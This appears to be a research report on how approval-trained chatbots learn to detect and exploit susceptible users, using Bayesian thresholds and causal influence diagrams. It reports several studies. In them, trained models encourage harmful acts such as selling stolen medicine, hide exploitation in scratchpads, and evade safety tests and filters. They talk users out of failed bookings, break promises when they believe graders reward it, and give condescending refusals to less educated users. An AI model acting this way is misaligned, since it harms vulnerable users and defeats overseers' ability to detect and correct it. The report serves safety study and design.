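A woman who writes to a chatbot at four in the morning that her husband has just died has told it something about what kind of user she is, and the hour suggests that she isn't sleeping. Even users who disclose nothing leave clues in their wording. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from people's writing. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls it "implicit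 personalization" when a model deduces a user's background from the wording of a prompt and changes its answer accordingly.

A system with a memory can carry these clues from one conversation to the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more with users when given stored profiles of them, although at least one model was an exception. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Models that used a memory system agreed with the misconception more often than models that were given the old conversation itself. These results show that stored information about a user can change the replies that user receives, though agreeing with people is not the same as manipulating them.

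In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that people can't choose to withhold. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Before participants knew that the model was using their measurements, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, they moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

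The other conversations had neither the instructions nor the measurements, so the instructions may have mattered as much as the measurements. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs that the model was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of comparisons when it had both, 15% when it had only the instructions, and 3% when it had only the measurements. A model that receives a signal also needs something that leads it to use the signal, such as an instruction or a reward.

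Signals of a person's state can be misleading, too. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models about 2.4 million private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The models predicted the adolescents' questionnaire answers better for experiences that are visible in messages, such as hostility from peers, than for feelings such as being supported. They often took a friend's kind message as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent reported otherwise. Even when their predictions were close to the true scores on average, they could fail to identify who was struggling most.

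This limits what a chatbot can infer about a user. But a chatbot optimized for approval needs only a cue that is much more common among people who reward pressure than among people who don't, and it can use that cue without detecting how anyone feels.

### How strong a signal has to be

Suppose that after reading a message, the chatbot should assign probability *p* to the user being susceptible. The better reply is then the same as for a whole population in which a share *p* is susceptible, so pressure pays when

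$$0.40p > 0.20(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac13.$$

Before the chatbot reads anything, *p* is 2%. How far a cue raises it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of susceptible users who show the cue, *a*, divided by the share of other users who show it, *b*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}.$$

When *p* is one third, the left side is one half, so pressure benefits the chatbot only if the likelihood ratio is above 24.5. If the chatbot pressures everyone who shows the cue and is honest with everyone else, its average gain per reply is 0.008*a* − 0.196*b*. When that is negative, the chatbot does better by ignoring the cue.

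| Susceptible users who show the cue | Other users who show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a user with the cue is susceptible | Best gain per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 34% | 0.00008 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 67% | 0.00302 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 79% | 0.00622 |
| 100% | 0% | no limit | 100% | 0.008 |

A cue that half of susceptible users and 2% of others show is just strong enough for targeted pressure to increase approvals. Among a million users, the chatbot would pressure 10,000 susceptible people and 19,600 others to gain 80 approvals. With a cue this weak, the harm extends beyond susceptible users, and most of the people pressured would dislike it. With better cues, the chatbot would gain more approvals and pressure fewer people who aren't susceptible.

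Susceptible users get some protection from being rare. A test that is equally accurate for both types of user would have to be right about 96% of the time before the system gained from applying pressure. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a language model identified people's gender with 76% accuracy from the advertisements they had been shown. A test of susceptibility with the same accuracy would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

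Weak cues can add up, however. If two cues occur independently among users of the same type, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two cues that are each five times as common among susceptible users as among others have a combined likelihood ratio of 25. Real cues usually overlap, and a user who mentions being lonely and then having no friends has not provided two independent pieces of evidence. Still, a long conversation or a stored memory gives a system many chances to collect cues.

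A trait that is useless by itself can also make another cue much more valuable. In the version of the example where 5% of users over 65 and 1.25% of the rest are susceptible, knowing only a user's age gains the chatbot nothing. But age changes the ratio another cue must exceed to make pressure worthwhile. That threshold is 24.5 when age is unknown, 9.5 for older users and 39.5 for younger ones. If the chatbot knows users' ages and sees the cue with a ratio of 25, its best policy is to pressure only the older users who show it. This gains 0.00124 per reply, more than fifteen times the gain from the cue alone.

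If training rewards approval, and users who show a certain cue approve of pressure more often, training can strengthen a chatbot's tendency to pressure people who show that cue, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

### The experiment with 2% susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces such habits. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. In one of their four settings, it played a therapist to simulated users with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Before each user's message, the model received notes about the user's age, job, history and character. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

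A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The simulated susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged what they already wanted to do.

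The chatbot learned to encourage susceptible users. One, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep the inventory looking right. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it still singled them out and treated them about as badly as when they were much more common. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of susceptible users in the training data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if little of its training text mentions the city. If so, a company with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of examples of even a very rare type of user.

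The notes in this experiment made the users' types unusually easy to recognize, like the perfect cue in the last row of the table. In follow-up tests, half of the users were susceptible and the researchers changed what the chatbot could see:

- In one test, the notes differed only in hints about users' favourite colours, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes implied that users were gullible.
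- In another, it had no notes and the messages of the two types were hard to tell apart. It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two.
- In a third, both types began with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was susceptible. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The result for colours shows that the chatbot can tell users apart by any cue that correlates with approval of harmful replies, even without a concept of vulnerability. The figures of 75% and 20% are less alarming than they look, because a cue that separated users only that well would have a likelihood ratio of 3.75, which is far too low to make pressure worthwhile in the chatbot example at a base rate of 2%. Williams and colleagues also expect these figures to depend on how common susceptible users are.

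### Why tests and filters missed it

After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In these tests, a model answers quiz questions, comments on somebody's poem or completes a sentence. Nothing in the prompts suggests that the user is susceptible, so the chatbot answered as it would answer a typical user. In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers guessed that the chatbot would show much more sycophancy and toxicity if the test prompts included the character traits that mark a user as susceptible.

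The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked it to explain its plans in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only occasionally wrote openly about exploiting someone.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This made little difference to the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safer.

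The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the therapy setting the chatbot still became more harmful, even though the filter was eventually rejecting almost every conversation with susceptible users. The conversations that passed the filter included mildly encouraging replies, which users rated above cautious ones, and the chatbot apparently extrapolated from these to much worse advice. In a setting where the chatbot booked tickets with a tool that always failed, filtering stopped it from claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

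### Users and paid raters

Companies often train chatbots on judgments from paid raters instead of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it cannot tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses. It can exploit only weaknesses common enough among raters that doing so raises its average rating. When users do the judging, the person who judges the reply has also revealed traits in the conversation.

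This puts a chatbot trained on paid ratings in roughly the situation the averaged-response model describes. If 2% of raters approved of pressure, as in the chatbot example, training would favour honesty, but if 2% of users did, training could reward pressuring only those users. User feedback may therefore be riskier than paid ratings, even if users are no easier to fool than raters.

The advantage disappears when raters hold the conversations themselves, as some do, because they then reveal their own traits. Paid raters can also share weaknesses, such as not noticing a plausible error, and a chatbot can exploit these weaknesses without telling the raters apart.

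### Larger models and later experiments

The original experiment has clear limits. Williams and colleagues' largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Language models supplied the users, the ratings and most of the measurements of harm. Real users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations that researchers had flagged for potential distortion. This suggests that the reward is plausible, but it doesn't show that training on such approval would teach a chatbot to target particular people.

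*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. When the models played a therapist and had notes describing the user as easily influenced, larger models learned to exploit susceptible users less than smaller models did (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). When the models played a general assistant and had to infer susceptibility from how eagerly a user sought validation, larger models exploited susceptible users more (+0.81).

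To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the second setting more like the first, one step at a time. Giving the model a therapist's role was enough to stop exploitation from increasing with model size, but larger models became clearly safer only when differences in writing style were also removed. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more cautiously when a prompt states that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at picking up and exploiting subtle hints. If that pattern holds for much larger models, a test that labels its users as vulnerable could make a model look safer than it is with real users, who are seldom labeled that way.

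The same study also found that larger models in the therapy setting often earned high ratings with safer replies rather than exploitative ones, and that asking the user questions was one feature that raised ratings. The chatbot example excludes this possibility because it allows only two replies. If an honest but warmer reply also won approval from 90% of susceptible users and at least 80% of everyone else, the chatbot would gain nothing from pressure, however well it could recognize susceptible users.

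*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides related evidence from a more capable model. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewarded. Some documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing a task over honesty while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a task.

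| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. None of these tests involved vulnerable users, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested, which were mostly in coding. But if a chatbot similarly treated the user as its grader, it might not need thousands of examples to learn which users reward pressure. It could work out what a new user would approve of and act on that, though no experiment has yet tested whether it would.

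### Unequal treatment without targeting

A system can treat vulnerable people worse without gaining anything from it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024; presented at AAAI in 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or someone who was not a native English speaker. The drop was largest for users with both traits. On science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

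Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. About 44% of the refusals to less educated users that the researchers examined were condescending or mocking. In one, Claude told a user that the question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

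In the test, the models had no approval to win from these users and nothing to sell them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the worse answers. The training text may contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language. Raters who knew little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes. Training may also have discouraged models from answering when they might mislead someone. If raters' mistakes are to blame, the worse answers are a by-product of seeking approval, but prejudice in the text would have the same effect without any reward. The experiment shows that the models treated people differently, but not that they did so because they were rewarded for it. The biographies were also artificial, and some were close to caricature.

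To find out whether a system is targeting people, researchers have to vary its goal as well as the user. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. In one of its 540 scenarios, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

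Jiang and colleagues paired each message from a vulnerable customer with one that differed by a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured how often replies used the customer's situation to push the company's preferred option, with and without a sales goal. If *e* is that rate, their measure of targeting is

$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}}-e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}})-(e_{\text{goal, control}}-e_{\text{no goal, control}}).$$

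If a model treated poor customers worse both with and without the goal, the difference would cancel out of τ. Across the nine open models, τ was 6.7 percentage points for anxious customers and 10.4 for those short of money. It was slightly negative for customers who didn't understand the subject, and there was no effect for those with nobody to ask. In all, 12 of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to push the goal.

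Two of OpenAI's models did not show this tendency. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's option. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it fairly often but exploited customers short of money less than other customers, and it advised one of them not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Understanding what customers disclose therefore does not inevitably lead to this tendency.

The study shows that some recent models, without special training, will use what a person discloses against that person. These models were following an instruction and could earn no reward from the customer. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show that anxious customers are easier to persuade.

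### Protection and exploitation from the same signal

GPT-5.4-mini needed to know that a customer was short of money in order to advise against an unnecessary purchase. Protecting people according to their needs requires some of the same information as exploiting them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but acknowledges that a model that understands a user's emotional vulnerabilities could use them to write more persuasive messages.

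AI companies already infer vulnerability to protect people. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal. The estimate can change, so an account that began with the adult version may later move to ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. This removes some of the wording that makes young adolescents feel close to a chatbot.

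TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* describes adults whom ChatGPT mistakenly put in the teenage version, and reports that the system errs on the side of caution when it is uncertain. Adults can correct the error by proving their age, which may require a selfie or an identity document.

Erring on the side of caution can be reasonable, because protecting a user may require weaker evidence than exploiting one. Suppose that leaving a susceptible user without a safeguard does ten times as much harm as imposing it on someone who doesn't need it. The safeguard is then worthwhile when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11. From a base rate of 2%, reaching that threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 4.9, compared with 24.5 for pressure. The weakest cue in the table, with a ratio of 10, would therefore justify the safeguard but would not make pressure worthwhile.

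Withholding the signal altogether would prevent a system from either protecting or exploiting people. In principle, a designer could instead provide enough information for the system to protect people but not enough for it to gain from exploiting them. But other information about users can remove this margin. Among users over 65 in the earlier example, a ratio of 9.5 was enough to make pressure worthwhile, so a chatbot that also had users' ages could exploit even this weak cue.

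Detecting distress is harder than estimating age, because distress can begin in the middle of a conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the system can notify parents when it detects signs of acute distress in their child. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests of these alerts by Common Sense Media, an American organization that campaigns for children's safety online. A tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes writing about cutting herself, and no alert reached the linked parent account. Another wrote for half an hour, including about needing a plan "to end it", and again no alert arrived, nor did one after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

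These tests don't measure how often the system misses cases, and they can't show whether it failed to detect the distress or detected it and didn't send an alert. Sending an alert can also do harm, since it reveals something private and a false one could make a teenager less willing to ask for help. When an alert is missed, the distress may still have affected the chatbot's replies, because a company can have a weak system for protecting distressed users and a chatbot that responds to every sign of distress.

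Such inferences can help or harm users, depending largely on what the company does with them and what it rewards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟* reports that OpenAI shows no advertisements on teenagers' accounts, which removes one commercial reason to exploit what it infers about them. It also reports that OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* is more sceptical and notes that such a system collects ever more data about how people behave. OpenAI could use the same data for another purpose if its policy changed.

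Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change from conversations alone. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognize replies that exploit a customer's disclosure. The best program was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and a reply that promoted the company's option. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time. The trained programs missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to the matched controls, possibly because replies that mention someone's anxiety to comfort them share many words with replies that mention it to make a sale.

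## Adding human types to a causal influence diagram

The three-node diagram of a recommender cannot show that one user is lonely and another is not. Two more nodes fix this, one for the user's type and one for whatever the system observes about it. An analyst can then ask about control, response and information separately for each type of user. This report derives the extension from published definitions. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) also adds types to influence diagrams, but its types represent players' differing beliefs about the game they are in and about one another's beliefs, not how easily a person gives in to influence.

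### The extended diagram

For the chatbot example, the diagram has five nodes:

- *T*, the user's type, which is typical or susceptible
- *S*, the type signal, such as a mention of having nobody to talk to
- *D*, the chatbot's reply, which is the decision
- *M*, the user's state of mind after reading the reply
- *U*, the user's approval, which is the utility

An arrow runs from *T* to *S* because users of different types write different messages, and another runs from *S* to *D* because the chatbot reads the message before it replies. Arrows from *D* and *T* to *M* allow the same reply to frighten one user and annoy another. *M* and *T* both have arrows to *U*, so type can also affect approval directly, as it would if some users approved of everything more readily than others. The structural functions are

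$$S=f^S(T,\varepsilon^S),\qquad M=f^M(D,T,\varepsilon^M),\qquad U=f^U(M,T,\varepsilon^U).$$

*T* can affect both what users write and how they react, whereas a random term feeds into only one node. The chatbot can therefore use what users write to learn about how they react.

The arrow from *D* to *M* belongs in the diagram if the reply changes the state of mind of even one type. For the other types, the function for *M* need not depend on *D*. The graph therefore can't show that a route of influence exists for only 2% of users. To find that out, the analyst has to estimate the functions for each type.

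### Control within a type

To test for control within a type, the analyst takes the definition of an instrumental control incentive and adds the type to the conditions. For some alternative reply *d*, every optimal policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{M_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,\,T=t]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,\,T=t].$$

The analyst can condition on *T* even if the chatbot cannot observe it. Suppose the chatbot has no signal of *T* and is therefore honest with everyone. Typical users approve with probability 0.80, which would fall to 0.60 if they were in the state of mind that pressure produces. For susceptible users, the same change would raise approval from 0.50 to 0.90. A control incentive exists within both types, but it favours honesty with typical users and pressure with susceptible users.

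The standard definition already depends on what the agent observes. As Carey and colleagues word it, there is a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ in at least one set of observations that has a positive probability. If *S* reveals *T*, the standard test therefore covers every type, however rare. If *S* is noisy, the test averages over the types that remain possible:

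$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,p(d,t).$$

A cue might appear in 50% of susceptible users and 0.5% of others. A user who shows it then has a 67% chance of being susceptible, so an honest reply earns 0.60 on average and a pressuring one earns 0.80. The gap of 0.20 is half of what it would be if the chatbot knew the user was susceptible.

Averaging can also hide the incentive completely. If a cue raised the probability to one third, both replies would get an average approval of 0.70, and the standard test would find no control incentive among users who showed the cue. Yet pressure would lower approval by 0.20 for two thirds of them and raise it by 0.40 for the rest. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but any cue that brought the probability close to one third would leave a gap small enough to dismiss.

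### Response and the value of knowing a type

The chatbot can respond to type only through the signal. In the diagram, a directed path runs from *T* through *S* to *D*, and the signal is informative about approval because both depend on type. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on *T*. Whether that incentive exists and how valuable it is to learn the type both depend on the quality of the signal.

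| What the chatbot observes | Best approval per reply | Does every optimal policy respond to type? | Further gain from knowing the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.794 | No | 0.008 |
| A cue shown by 50% of susceptible users and 5% of others | 0.794 | No | 0.008 |
| A cue shown by 50% of susceptible users and 0.5% of others | 0.797 | Yes | 0.005 |
| A perfect signal | 0.802 | Yes | 0 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, so analysts need to check both. An audit that measured only the value of information would give the best score to the chatbot that pressures every susceptible user, because that chatbot has nothing left to learn. An audit that looked only for a response incentive would clear the chatbot in the first row, although it would start to target people if an update gave it a good enough signal.

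Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a trait if it would have treated each person the same way had the trait been different. They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair if and only if there is a response incentive on the trait. With a perfect signal, every optimal policy pressures susceptible users but would have been honest with them had they been typical.

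But a chatbot that gives a distressed user extra help breaks the same standard. Critics of counterfactual fairness argue that it can be acceptable for a trait to affect a decision through some causal paths but not others. For example, it might be acceptable for a chatbot to reply more gently to a grieving user who asks for gentleness, but not to use the grief to sell something. Carey and colleagues leave to future work a version of the response incentive that separates these paths, so for now the analyst has to look at which reply each type receives.

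### When replies change a user's type

So far, the chatbot could discover a user's type but not change it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) includes a causal influence diagram in which a system's outputs affect the later states of its user. A system that maximizes the sum of its rewards then has an incentive to move the user into states that make later rewards easier to obtain. Adding this effect to the chatbot's diagram requires a copy of each node for every reply, with an arrow from each reply to the user's type at the next one.

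A chatbot can get at most 0.80 approval per reply from a typical user, but it can get 0.90 from a susceptible one. If pressure makes people susceptible, for example by persuading them that nobody else will help, the chatbot can give up approval now to get more later. Suppose each pressuring reply has a 10% chance of making a typical user permanently susceptible. Such a reply lowers approval by 0.20 immediately and raises expected approval by 0.01 in every later reply, so it increases the expected total if more than 20 replies follow. In conversations of 22 replies or more, a chatbot that maximized total approval would start by pressuring typical users, even though they dislike it.

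When types were fixed, the chatbot could gain at most 0.40 times the share of susceptible users, or 0.008 per reply, from targeting. That limit no longer holds if the chatbot can increase the share. The change is also hard to reverse, because a user who has become susceptible approves of honest replies only half the time, and the chatbot would lose 0.40 per reply by going back to honesty.

The chatbot has an incentive to make a user susceptible only if it will later exploit that user. If it were certain to be honest from then on, making the user susceptible would lower approval from 0.80 to 0.50, so it would have reason to avoid doing so. An analyst therefore has to assume a policy for the later replies before applying the single-decision tests to a series of them.

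Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out a similar investment for an AI adviser that can only talk. His model tracks a person's reliance, *r*, which is the probability of doing what the adviser recommends instead of what the person would have done anyway. He gives the example of someone who stops checking an assistant's driving directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way without it. Reliance changes from one round to the next by

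$$r_{n+1}=(1-\delta)\,r_n+\eta\,(1-r_n),$$

where δ is how fast it fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. In each round, the adviser sends either the most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The second kind costs it *c* in immediate approval. Each unit of reliance adds α to the approval of every later message, on the assumption that people who rely on an adviser question it less. Building reliance can pay only if the adviser gives enough weight to the future. If the next round's reward counts γ times as much as the current one's, the threshold is

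$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c(1-\delta)}.$$

In Oberman's numerical example, *c* is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade within a session, so the threshold is about 0.91. A reliance-building message lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. With γ at 0.95, each round of delay reduces the value of that gain by 5%. The total gain exceeds the initial loss if there are fifteen later rounds, but not if there are fourteen. If reliance returns to zero after each session, the best policy therefore never builds it in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

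Oberman's person is also a representative human, with a single value of η. If one user's reliance grew twice as fast, with η at 0.02, then by the same formula it would be worthwhile to build that reliance in sessions of only seven rounds. A designer who limited sessions to 15 rounds based on the typical user would not protect that person.

In the model, checking individual messages is also a poor safeguard, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do. A check on how far each message changes behaviour would miss this. An outside cap on influence limits how much control the person can still lose, but the adviser may gain by building reliance up to the cap. Short sessions without memory can remove the incentive to build reliance, but they also remove the continuity that makes an assistant useful. Neither measure undoes what the adviser's influence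 has already done to the person's circumstances.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots change their users' states. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compares statistical models of real chat logs in which 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because an illness that was getting worse anyway could produce a similar pattern. Neither study tested whether the changed users then rewarded manipulation more.

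### Vulnerability as a situation

If replies can change a user's type, a label that a company attaches at registration may soon be out of date. The same user can be safe in one conversation and at risk in the next. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards should apply to vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups. It defines a situation by four elements: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the user's developing relationship with the system, and the technical and commercial setting, which includes memory, constant availability and rewards for engagement.

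This changes where *T* belongs in the diagram. A fixed trait would have no arrows leading into it, but a situation has several, some of them from the system. The company designs the setting, and the chatbot's earlier replies help form the relationship. Xu and colleagues borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for harm that an attempt to help produces or makes worse, as when a chatbot meant to relieve loneliness replaces the friendships that would have relieved it. In the diagram, this is an arrow from reply to later type, which can exist even if nobody intended the harm and the system gains nothing from it.

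Xu and colleagues object to group labels partly because people can belong to several groups at once. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. The rules for older adults, chronically ill people and isolated people may conflict, and applying the strictest one would restrict this user most because she has the most needs. A list of groups would also miss people who fit no category but have just lost a job or ended a marriage.

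Xu and colleagues still think that belonging to a group should raise the level of protection from the start, and that the conversation should then decide the response. An adolescent whose idea of a relationship is forming through thousands of ordinary chats may never say anything that reveals the risk, leaving age as the only warning. This resembles the use of Bayes' rule in the chatbot example, where age sets the initial probability that a user is susceptible and later cues revise it.

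They also want a system to infer no more than it needs to reply and to discard each assessment when the situation ends. That would make it harder for weak cues to accumulate over months into a strong signal, though a system could still draw the same inference again in every conversation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably recognize situations and adjust to them as the framework requires. Until they can, a cruder rule based on age may protect more people.

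### Routes that exist for everyone

*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) describes vulnerability to manipulation as layered. Everybody has an ordinary level of it, and a trait, a circumstance or an unequal relationship can add more. This raises the question of whether some routes of influence exist for every type, including the most careful reasoners.

The model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* suggests that they do. A user starts out undecided about whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current confidence. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports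 the opinion she just voiced, and makes up evidence if necessary. The user assumes every report is impartial and updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. It happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic.

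Two safeguards helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true evidence could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to mention. When the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much, she was deceived less often and could recognize a very sycophantic chatbot. But moderate levels of sycophancy still raised the rate of false certainty. Even with both safeguards, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of replies were sycophantic. An informed user was worse off with a chatbot that selected truths than with one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

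The diagram should therefore include the arrow from reply to belief for every human type. A modeller can't leave it out on the grounds that most people think critically, because the reply influences even the simulated user, who reasons perfectly. A user's type still affects the size of the risk, since knowing about sycophancy changes how strong the influence is.

The simulation also shows that differences between users can arise during the conversation. All the simulated users started out identical, so surveying their traits beforehand would not have revealed any differences. But when the chatbot was highly sycophantic, many became certain of the truth while others became certain of the falsehood, because the opinions they voiced early on differed by chance and the chatbot reinforced them.

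The model doesn't include friends, doctors or newspapers, so the user cannot check what the chatbot tells her. Its rates therefore don't indicate how often real people are misled. Also, the chatbot's only objective is to support the user's latest statement, and her final certainty is a by-product of this.

### Changing the graph to remove the incentive

Designers can try to remove an incentive by deleting an arrow, which changes either what the system observes or how it calculates its reward. The table lists several such changes to the chatbot example, again with a 10% chance that pressure makes a typical user susceptible.

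| Change | Does it pay to pressure a susceptible user? | Does it pay to make a typical user susceptible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, in conversations of 22 replies or more |
| Remove every type signal | Only as part of pressuring everyone | Yes, in conversations of 26 replies or more |
| Reward each reply separately | Yes | No |
| Ignore reward gained by changing the user's later type | Yes | No |
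| Ignore reward gained by changing the user's later type or current state of mind | No | No |

Removing the type signal means deleting the arrow from *S* to *D*. In a short conversation, the chatbot then does best by being honest with everyone, but it can no longer adapt its replies to protect people.

Complete removal is hardly possible anyway, because the chatbot has to read the user's message, which is itself a signal. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable means little in practice if other variables act as proxies for it. Everitt and colleagues add that a system can gain access to a sensitive trait through unanticipated correlations.

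Removing the signal also doesn't stop a chatbot from creating susceptible users. A chatbot that knew nothing about its users could pressure all of them from the first message. It would lose approval at first and gain it later, as more users became susceptible, and over 26 replies it would earn slightly more approval than an honest chatbot. Hiding the type therefore makes the conversation needed for this strategy only four replies longer.

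The *MONA* method has the opposite strengths because it rewards each reply separately. A chatbot trained this way would gain nothing by changing a user's type for future replies, but it would still gain by pressuring users who were already susceptible.

The last two rows of the table are examples of the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues propose. If *Z* is the delicate part of the world, training rewards each action *a* as if *Z* had developed in the way it would have after a default action, *ā*. Apart from a constant that does not depend on *a*, the objective is

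$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

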